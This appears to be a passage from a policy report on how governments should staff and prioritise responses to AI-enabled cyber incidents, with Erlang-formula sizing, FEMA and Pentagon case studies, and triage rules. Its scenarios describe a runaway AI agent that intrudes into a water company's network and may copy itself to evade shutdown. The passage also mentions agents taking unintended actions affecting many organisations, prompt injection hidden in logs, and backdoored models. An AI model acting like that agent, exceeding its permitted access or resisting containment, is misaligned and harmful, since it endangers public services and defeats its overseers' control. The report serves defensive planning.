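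The EU Cybersecurity Reserve consists of private companies that have agreed in advance to provide incident response. Its legal basis is the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025. That August the European Commission gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, €36 million to run the reserve for three years. An equal split would give each member state about €440,000 a year, enough for a modest team but not for a long national emergency.

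A member state that requests help from the reserve must get an answer within 48 hours, but the specialists may start later. If the hours the EU has paid for aren't needed, states can use them for preparation, such as testing hospital networks. This makes the reserve easier to justify in a quiet year and lets the companies get to know some of the systems before an attack.

Allied teams are most useful when they can connect remotely. On 22 February 2022 Lithuania announced that a cyber rapid response team from six EU countries would help Ukraine. Russia's full invasion began two days later, before the team had travelled. An Iranian cyberattack hit Albania's government in July 2022, and American military specialists went there later that year to look for remaining intruders. They strengthened the recovery, but they arrived long after the initial damage.

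### When the responsible company has the best experts

In the Arizona incident, nobody understands the agent better than the Californian developer that built it. The developer's senior engineer knows how to stop it, which logs matter and whether it could have copied itself. She also owns shares in the developer, and her account of the night may decide whether the water company can sue. Should the government recruit her for the response?

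The government could appoint someone who works for an AI developer as a special government employee, a status for people expected to work no more than 130 days a year. She could keep her salary from the developer, and some ethics rules would relax. But criminal law would still ordinarily forbid her from taking a substantial part in a matter that directly affects her own finances or her employer's. Ethics officials count shares and options as part of her finances as soon as she receives them, even if she cannot yet sell them. According to Wolfram, OPM's draft page has a similar rule that members would never advise on matters tied to their employers.

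These rules would exclude the best-informed people from almost every control incident. They could also exclude people outside the developer, because technology companies invest in one another. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, so some of their engineers might have to stay out of an incident involving Claude. According to the study, waivers are sometimes possible, and the rules apply differently to contractors. Hiring the engineer as a contractor would avoid much of the paperwork, but her shares would still give her the same reasons to protect the company.

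The developer's employee can do most of what the government needs without joining it. At 01:00 she stops the agent, preserves the logs and tells the lead agency what the agent can do. Her bias does little harm then, since stopping too much would mainly hurt her own company. The danger begins at 01:30, when she reports that no copy is still running. If she is wrong and the water company reconnects its pumps, the agent could get back in.

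Someone else therefore has to confirm her report. The cloud company can check which servers are active, and the water company can check for new login attempts. A government tester or a nonprofit evaluator can then examine the agent's behaviour. OpenAI controlled the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation, which shows why the examiner's access should not depend on the developer's goodwill that night. The lead agency should settle access in a standing agreement with each major developer.

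Engineers from a rival developer could help, since they know similar systems and have no reason to hide the affected developer's fault. But they might have reasons to exaggerate it, and the affected developer would not want them reading its code. The lead agency could ask them a narrow question, such as whether a particular log entry is a sign of copying, and withhold the rest of the evidence. The affected developer's former employees could also help, but they may still own shares in the company or have signed confidentiality agreements.

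In an extreme emergency, officials might need the developer's engineer to direct the containment herself. Ethics lawyers could draft a waiver for this beforehand, limited to stopping the agent and expiring after 48 hours. It should exclude any decision about the cause, the company's liability or the restart. The government should also publish the waiver afterwards, because the public is already quite suspicious. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that ethics watchdogs demanded answers about executives' outside interests when more of them joined Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit for technology executives.

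### Counting the same person twice

Conflict rules and competing duties can empty a reserve at the moment a government calls it. Suppose a national reserve has 100 AI specialists, and an agent from one large developer has entered many companies' networks. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic:

| Employer | On the list | Why some cannot come | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | 30 | Stopping the agent, and barred by conflict rules | 0 |
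| Cloud company that hosts it | 20 | Tracing it through customers' servers | 0 |
| Rival developer | 25 | 14 are checking their own agents for the same fault | 11 |
| National laboratories | 15 | 6 already belong to another federal emergency team | 9 |
| Universities and nonprofits | 10 | 2 cannot leave their current work | 8 |
| Total | 100 | | 28 |

The reserve has lost 72 people, including everyone who knows the agent and the servers it runs on. Many of them are still working on the incident, so the country has not lost their skill. But the government counted them as extra help when they were already part of the first response, and an engineer who is busy at the cloud company cannot also help a hospital that is waiting for a reservist.

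The same double counting occurs with National Guard members who have civilian cyber jobs. Requiring applicants to hold a clearance already, as the American draft does, could make it worse, because people with clearances tend to work for the military, the laboratories or defence contractors, which may already plan to use them in an emergency. Retainers have a similar weakness, because a security company can promise the same 20 specialists to a ministry, a bank and a power company. The company may even be the source of the incident, as CrowdStrike was in July 2024.

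A reserve can correct for this by recording each member's other duties and asking employers to state in writing when they would refuse to release a member. Planners should then count the available members separately for each kind of incident. The engineer from the agent's developer would count as zero for an incident involving her company's model and as one for an attack using another developer's model. An unannounced test call on a weekend would give an even more accurate count, since it would show how many members answer and how many their employers release.

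### AI tools as extra capacity

AI models can do some of the work when there are too few specialists, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the July attack. A small county could use similar models to summarise logs, compare backups or draft instructions for staff. It would not have to wait for clearance or travel, or risk losing the help to a family emergency, but the developer could switch the model off.

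An AI model frees fewer specialists than it first appears to, because somebody has to check its results. If four people on a team of ten are reading logs, a model might free three of them and leave the fourth to check its conclusions against the original records. People would still have to replace a damaged pump controller and decide which hospital gets the only spare one. The logs may also contain a prompt injection aimed at the model, so the safest starting point is to let it read copies of the evidence and to require a person's approval for any change to a live system.

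Relying on one supplier creates a more serious problem. If the runaway agent and the responders' assistant use the same model, both may share the flaw that caused the incident. Stopping the agent may also mean suspending the model for everyone, including the responders. This could affect several countries at once. OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and ENISA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ENISA also runs the EU's reserve, so it would need another supplier's tools for an incident that began at OpenAI.

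The White House memorandum tells national security agencies to buy models from several vendors and to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That protects a military cyber team from losing its AI assistant without warning. But a contract that requires approval before any shutdown could delay a developer that has to stop a dangerous model at 01:00. Contracts should allow an emergency stop with immediate notice, and the team should have a second model ready.

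At least one of the models should run on the responders' own machines. Hugging Face turned to such a model after commercial ones had refused to handle attack code, and a hospital that has disconnected its network could not reach an online service. The responders need to install the model beforehand on a powerful enough computer and test it on sample logs that include real attack code. They should also check where the model came from and keep it off the live network, since a downloaded model can contain a backdoor.

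## How much standing capacity is enough when several incidents strike at once?

Three specialist teams would be ample for a country with six serious AI-enabled incidents a year, provided that the incidents are unrelated. If one flaw causes all six on the same morning, three teams can help only half the victims. Besides the yearly number of incidents, planners therefore need to estimate how long each one occupies a team, how many could share a cause, and how long victims can manage without help.

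### From a scenario to a number of teams

Planners can size a response in five steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios.
2. List the tasks that responders would have to do in each.
3. Set a deadline for each task, based on when the harm becomes serious or irreversible.
4. Count the people and teams it would take to meet every deadline.
5. Decide how many incidents to cover at the same time.

For the runaway agent in the Arizona water company's network, the second and third steps might produce this list:

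| Task | Deadline | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the pumps' controls and run the pumps by hand | 1 hour | The company's own operators |
| Read the logs, find out what the agent reached, warn other victims | 4 hours | Two analysts at all times, working remotely |
| Check the pump controllers and rebuild damaged machines | 24 hours | Four engineers at all times, on site |
| Bring drinking water if the supply fails | 24 hours | City and state emergency services |
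| Relieve the company's tired operators | 5 days | Staff from other water companies, or contractors |

A national team would do the work of the analysts and engineers. With a leader, the team would have seven people on duty at any moment, or 14 across two 12-hour shifts. If one in five is ill, on leave or away on a course, the team needs 18 members.

The deadlines determine what kind of capacity the country needs. Nobody outside the company can meet a one-hour deadline, so more national teams would not help with the pumps. The 4-hour and 24-hour tasks need people who are already employed, cleared and on call. The five-day task can wait for surge capacity.

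The last step is a political choice. Analysts can calculate how often three teams would be too few, but ministers have to decide whether that is often enough to justify paying for a fourth.

### Six unrelated incidents in a year

If each of the six incidents occupies one team for 30 days, they require 180 team-days of work a year, or an average of about half a team at work each day (180 / 365 = 0.49). A single team can still be too few, because unrelated incidents sometimes overlap by chance.

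The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published a formula for this problem in 1917, when telephone companies needed to know how many lines to install. The Erlang B formula gives the probability that a new call finds every line busy. Here the incidents are the calls and the teams are the lines. If the average load is *a* and there are *c* teams, the probability *B* is:

*B* = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ/*c*!)

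The expression *c*! means 1 × 2 × … × *c*. For two teams and a load of 0.49, the top of the fraction is 0.12 and the bottom is 1.61, which gives 7.5 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of teams and for shorter and longer incidents:

| Teams | 10 days per incident | 30 days per incident | 90 days per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 33% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 7.5% | 31% |
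| 3 | 0.06% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 4 | Under 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.6% |

If each incident occupies a team for 30 days, a country with one team would face about two incidents a year with no team free. With two teams, this would happen about once every two years, and with three, about once every 14 years.

Duration matters as much as frequency, because the load is the number of incidents multiplied by how long each one lasts. If incidents are equally frequent, three teams handling 90-day incidents are all busy more often than two teams handling 30-day incidents. The National Guard specialists in St. Paul stayed for 17 days, while rebuilding a large hospital network could take months. Planners who misjudge the duration could fund twice or half as many teams as they need.

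The formula is exact only if incidents arrive independently at a steady average rate, and if those that occur when every team is busy go without help or get it elsewhere instead of waiting for a team. The mix of long and short incidents doesn't matter as long as the average duration is correct.

### Six incidents on the same morning

The 1.2 percent chance of finding all teams busy was calculated for independent incidents and does not apply to those with a common cause. If a flawed update or a single AI agent hits six organisations at once, three teams can go to only three of them, leaving the other three without a team.

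If the country also has its six ordinary incidents a year, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of the three teams is already responding to one of them when the common-cause event begins.

The average share of time that teams spend working can be a badly misleading guide to how many are needed. If six incidents were spread across a year, the three teams would be at work about 16 percent of the time. If all six struck at once and the teams helped three victims for 30 days each, they would be at work only 8 percent of the time. An auditor who looked only at how busy the teams were might recommend cutting one after the second year, even though half the victims had gone without help.

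Shorter incidents help less on the first day. If each incident took 10 days instead of 30, three victims would still have no team that day, but their wait would fall from 30 days to 10.

A shared cause also helps responders, because they need to find it only once. Suppose a third of each 30-day job is diagnosis. Six unrelated incidents would take 180 team-days, but six with the same cause would take 130, because five of the victims could use the first team's findings. If the cause is an agent still running on a developer's servers, stopping it there helps all six at once, though engineers would still have to rebuild the machines at each site.

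Nobody knows how large a common-cause event planners should expect. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations that its agents had taken unintended actions affecting them, so six is a small number for intrusions by one company's agents, though most of those cases were probably far too minor to need a national team. Planners could test events with 3, 10 and 50 victims, for example, to find the size at which each part of the response fails.

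### Which scenarios to start from

The choice of scenarios, the first step of the method, can distort every later step. In the 2000s, the US government based its planning on 15 national scenarios, only one of which was a cyberattack. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 involved terrorism, which pushed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks.

Their August 2026 pilot study tries to avoid this kind of bias. For each of its four classes of AI crisis, from loss of control to the use of AI to concentrate power, the researchers chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, they asked whether somebody intended the harm, whether many people had access to the AI capability, and whether the AI system acted without human approval. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the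 most severe. They did not weight scenarios by likelihood, because they think nobody can estimate it well enough.

They then listed 65 things a government might need to do, each of them an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, raters answered these questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
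- Would the response fail without it, because there is no substitute?
- How much would it change the outcome, on a three-point scale?
- How much harm would it do to others, on the same kind of scale?

A government can combine the answers using different rules, depending on what it cares about most. For example, it can favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, or count only those that have no substitute in the very worst scenarios. Coordination ranked high under most of these rules. If that result holds, ministers who disagree about which AI threat is most likely could still agree to pay for better coordination.

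The pilot's results also suggest that counting response teams is not enough to judge capacity. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated were indispensable. Three excellent response teams would achieve little if nobody could get the hosting company to cut off the agent. Across all loss-of-control scenarios, 62 percent of the capability-scenario pairings involved something a government could not improvise in time, compared with 36 percent for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Governments have more existing machinery for cyberattacks and can adapt some of it during a crisis.

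These results are tentative because so few of the 65 capabilities were rated, and the researchers describe their own ratings as underpowered. They say that they "hold lightly" to the ranking, that a different team would have drawn different scenarios, and that judgements about things no state has ever done are informed guesses. The method also ranks priorities without allocating resources. It can show that a government needs to be able to contain a runaway system, but the government still has to work out the number of teams from deadlines and calculations like those above.

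### How the United States sized its chemical and nuclear force

In 2005 the Pentagon set a goal of responding to several catastrophic incidents at once, and began to create three forces of about 4,500 troops each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies. GAO's *Homeland Defense* (2009) found that the Pentagon did not regularly assign units to these forces for the first three years. The first force got its units in October 2008, and the other two were due to get theirs in 2009 and 2010.

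The government had scenarios and tasks but lacked the later steps of the method. Its list of more than 1,600 tasks did not specify which agency should do each one or when. The Pentagon had no national guidance on how much help it should be able to provide or how quickly, so it planned for the first force to provide support within 48 to 96 hours. That was too slow for some tasks, such as decontaminating people after a nuclear explosion, which needs to happen as soon as possible.

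GAO used Pentagon estimates to compare need and capacity after a 10-kiloton nuclear explosion in a large city, in which 138,000 people would need life-saving decontamination:

| People decontaminated by | First 24 hours | 24–48 hours | 48–72 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local services | 14,640 | 14,640 | 14,640 | 43,920 |
| State services | 1,350 | 5,400 | 10,800 | 17,550 |
| First federal military force | 1,350 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 12,150 |
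| Second federal military force | 0 | 0 | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Other federal teams | 270 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 2,430 |
| Their own efforts | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| Still waiting at the end | 112,390 | 77,870 | 35,070 | |

(GAO printed 14,460 for local services on the first day, but its total is correct only with 14,640.)

Over three days, the two military forces would have treated about 15,000 people, or 11 percent of those in need. Local services would have treated almost three times as many, and 24,000 people would have washed themselves. Providing enough military capacity to close the gap was not feasible. Even if every force could have treated its full daily rate of 5,400 people from the first hour, treating the 112,390 people still waiting after a day would have taken 21 forces, or about 94,000 troops.

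The Pentagon also struggled to fill the three forces. It had planned to use only full-time troops, but the wars overseas left too few, so it turned to the National Guard and the Army Reserve. One Guard aviation company belonged to three states, and each would have had to release its part.

In March 2010 the Pentagon changed the plan. It would keep one larger federal force, whose first troops would respond within 24 hours, and turn the other two largely into headquarters able to command several responses at once. The National Guard would form the ten regional homeland response forces of about 560 people each. Christine Wormuth, a senior Pentagon official, said governors would control the response "nine times out of 10" (Soucy, 2010, *DoD relooks at plans for Guard response capabilities*).

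The Pentagon replaced two large forces that would have arrived late with smaller ones that could arrive early. GAO's figures support that choice, since the second force would have treated nobody in the first two days. The smaller forces were also based in ten places, which helps if several cities are hit. However, Wormuth expected regional forces to reinforce one another in the largest emergencies. If every region had its own emergency, each would have only its own 560 people and whatever the single federal force could send.

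### How Britain tests its capabilities

For each major risk, the British government describes a reasonable worst case, the worst form of the risk that it considers plausible. It uses these cases to derive planning assumptions about what responders would face. It then checks how well prepared it is against those assumptions in its National Capabilities Assessment.

According to the Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated red team challenged the results by looking for weaknesses in them. The government also assesses local responders. These assessments began with a pilot in September 2024 and have since covered cyberattacks, telecoms failures and disruption to water, electricity and transport, among other subjects. They have exposed gaps between local and national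 plans.

The approach makes departments compare their plans with a defined level of need, which the Pentagon could not do in 2009. But the assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot see how large the shortfalls are. It is also only as reliable as the worst-case scenarios it uses. Before COVID-19, the government based its worst case for a pandemic on influenza. Mengesha and colleagues note that this left planners unprepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

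AI fits awkwardly into this system because the government treats it mainly as a long-term trend, not a sudden emergency. The risk register includes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and, since 2026, the failure of data infrastructure, so it would cover some effects of an AI incident. But each worst case describes only one risk, so a capability could be judged large enough for a cyberattack and for a storm, yet be too small for both in the same week. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its risk method to consider more than one scenario per risk, with changes from 2027, and plans independent panels on crises that affect the whole country. Both the review and the panels would be good places to test combinations of risks.

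### What happened when American disasters overlapped

The best figures on overlapping emergencies come from FEMA. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* gives the share of FEMA's incident management staff who were free to deploy in each month from January 2024 to August 2025. These are some of the months:

| Month | Disasters and emergencies with staff in the field | Incident staff available |
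|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 73 | 35% |
| June 2024 | 82 | 17% |
| October 2024 | 123 | 13% |
| November 2024 | 127 | 4% |
| August 2025 | 71 | 16% |

The average over the 20 months was 19 percent, but that would have been little reassurance in November 2024, when FEMA had sent a record 13,500 employees, some of them not fully trained for the work, to the areas hit by Hurricanes Helene and Milton. It had started that hurricane season in June with 17 percent of its incident staff free, down from 34 percent in June 2022, mostly because people were still working on earlier disasters.

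Staff availability depends on more than the number of disasters. FEMA was supporting slightly fewer disasters in August 2025 than in January 2024, but the share of its staff available was less than half as large. Some disasters need far more people than others, and recovery can last for years. In 2025 FEMA still expected to spend $527 million on Hurricane Sandy, which struck in 2012. As in the Erlang example, long jobs can occupy a whole workforce even if new jobs arrive no faster.

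FEMA was also short of people before the busy season of 2024. Government Executive (2023), citing a GAO audit, reported that the agency was more than 6,000 employees, or 35 percent, short of its own staffing model. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) later counted 4,321 departures in the 2025 fiscal year and another 2,545 between October 2025 and mid-May 2026, a period in which the agency hired only 134 people.

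FEMA planned to fill gaps with the Surge Capacity Force, which is made up of volunteers from other federal agencies. It expected about 240 volunteers for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 a year earlier, and the agencies that lend them had also been cutting staff. FEMA's backup therefore shrank along with its standing workforce. GAO reported in December 2025 that states rely extensively on FEMA and other federal agencies in major disasters, so they would find it hard to make up the difference.

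None of these audits covered an AI incident. A hurricane also gives several days' warning, so FEMA can move people beforehand. A country whose disaster staff are this stretched in a normal autumn would have few to spare if an AI-enabled attack cut off water to several cities.

### Standing teams, surge or hardening

A government with limited money can keep more teams ready, arrange for more people to come later, or help essential services withstand incidents on their own (hardening).

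Tasks due within hours require standing teams, but each additional team is idle for longer than the one before. In the example of six unrelated 30-day incidents, if the teams always go out in the same order, the first works about 121 days a year, the second 46, the third 11 and the fourth only 2. The fourth team's salaries will be hard to justify to a finance ministry. Like the companies in the EU's reserve, the teams can use quiet months to test hospital networks, but they should stay close enough to their equipment to leave on time.

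Surge capacity costs less than standing capacity in a quiet year. It suits tasks that can wait until people have travelled and learnt the system. For a common-cause event, planners should count only the surge staff whose employers would release them.

**Hardening** can reduce the number of incidents, shorten them, and help victims manage alone for longer. George Franco's essay in Small Wars Journal recommends the military practice of PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), which gives a unit three fallbacks for every essential system. An ambulance service, for example, could back up its telephones with a mobile network, a satellite link and radios. Franco suggests that one failure in the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the largest US pipeline for refined fuel, was a lack of planning for a manual shutdown and restart.

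A third response team helps slightly more than better backups when incidents are unrelated, but backups help more when many organisations fail at once. Suppose the country has two teams, and both are busy for 7.5 percent of new incidents. A third team would reduce this to 1.2 percent, while backups that halved the length of every incident to 15 days would reduce it to 2.4 percent. If six organisations fail together, the third team helps one more of them, but good backups help all six because they are already on site.

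Hardening has its own weaknesses. Thousands of companies have to pay for it, a government may be unable to check that they have done it, and it cannot be moved to where it is needed. Backups that all use the same software may fail from the same flaw. A small water company might never afford three fallbacks, so some victims will always need a response team.

Backups, surge teams and standing teams work best when planners match how long essential services can manage alone to how long help takes to arrive. If surge teams take three days to arrive, every essential service has to be able to keep people safe for at least three days, with some margin for delay. If a hospital can manage for only 12 hours, either it needs better backups or the country needs a standing team that can reach it in that time. Planners can make this comparison without guessing how many incidents there will be.

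### Who is helped first

However large the capacity, a big enough event will exceed it. Paramedics at a mass-casualty emergency sort patients by how urgently they need treatment and whether it would help. A lead agency could sort organisations in a similar way, using rules that it has published beforehand:

1. **Stop the shared source.** If one team can help to shut down the agent or close the flaw behind every incident, it does that first.
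2. **Go where people could soonest die or suffer serious injury.** The size of the organisation and the order of the calls do not count.
3. **Go where a team would change the outcome.** If the damage is complete and nobody is in danger, the victim can wait.
4. **Between equally urgent cases, choose the service that others depend on.** Electricity usually comes before payments, because payments need electricity.
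5. **Leave when the victim can manage alone.** The team makes the service safe and moves on, and others finish the recovery.

Suppose an AI agent disrupts six organisations at 06:00. The developer is already stopping it without outside help, and three teams are free:

| Victim | What happens without a team | How long it can manage | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call centre | Ambulances go to the wrong addresses | Already failing | 1 |
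| Hospital group | Staff on paper records start to make dangerous mistakes | 12 hours | 2 |
| Electricity distributor | Engineers cannot keep switching substations by hand | 24 hours | 3 |
| Water company | Exhausted staff can no longer run the pumps | 3 days | 4 |
| Payment processor | Shops accept only cash | A week, with hardship | 5 |
| County tax office | Bills go out late | Several weeks | 6 |

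Under the last rule, the team at the call centre can reach the water company in time if it can set up a safe backup in two days. If each team stayed for the full 30 days, none would arrive before the water company's operators gave out on the third day. Releasing teams early would also help in ordinary years. If there were six unrelated incidents a year and each occupied a team for only three days, a country with two teams would have both busy when a new incident struck in about one case in 900. Contractors and the victims' own staff would have to finish the work, so a country needs enough of them as well.

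An organisation that has paid for backups can object that these rules put it at the back of the queue, while a careless neighbour gets a team at once. Over time, this could discourage preparation. The lead agency still cannot let patients die to punish the managers of a careless hospital, but it can charge the hospital for the help or have a regulator require better backups afterwards. It can also promise prepared organisations a team within the holding time they have shown in a drill, and put them ahead of less urgent cases if that time is running out.

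Military bases are a harder case. CISA's infrastructure assessments give priority to services that the armed forces depend on, and during a war a government might send its first team to the power company that supplies a port. People at the hospital could die as a result. Ministers should decide openly and in advance which few sites can be moved ahead of the normal order and for how long, so that the duty officer with three teams and six callers at 06:00 does not have to.
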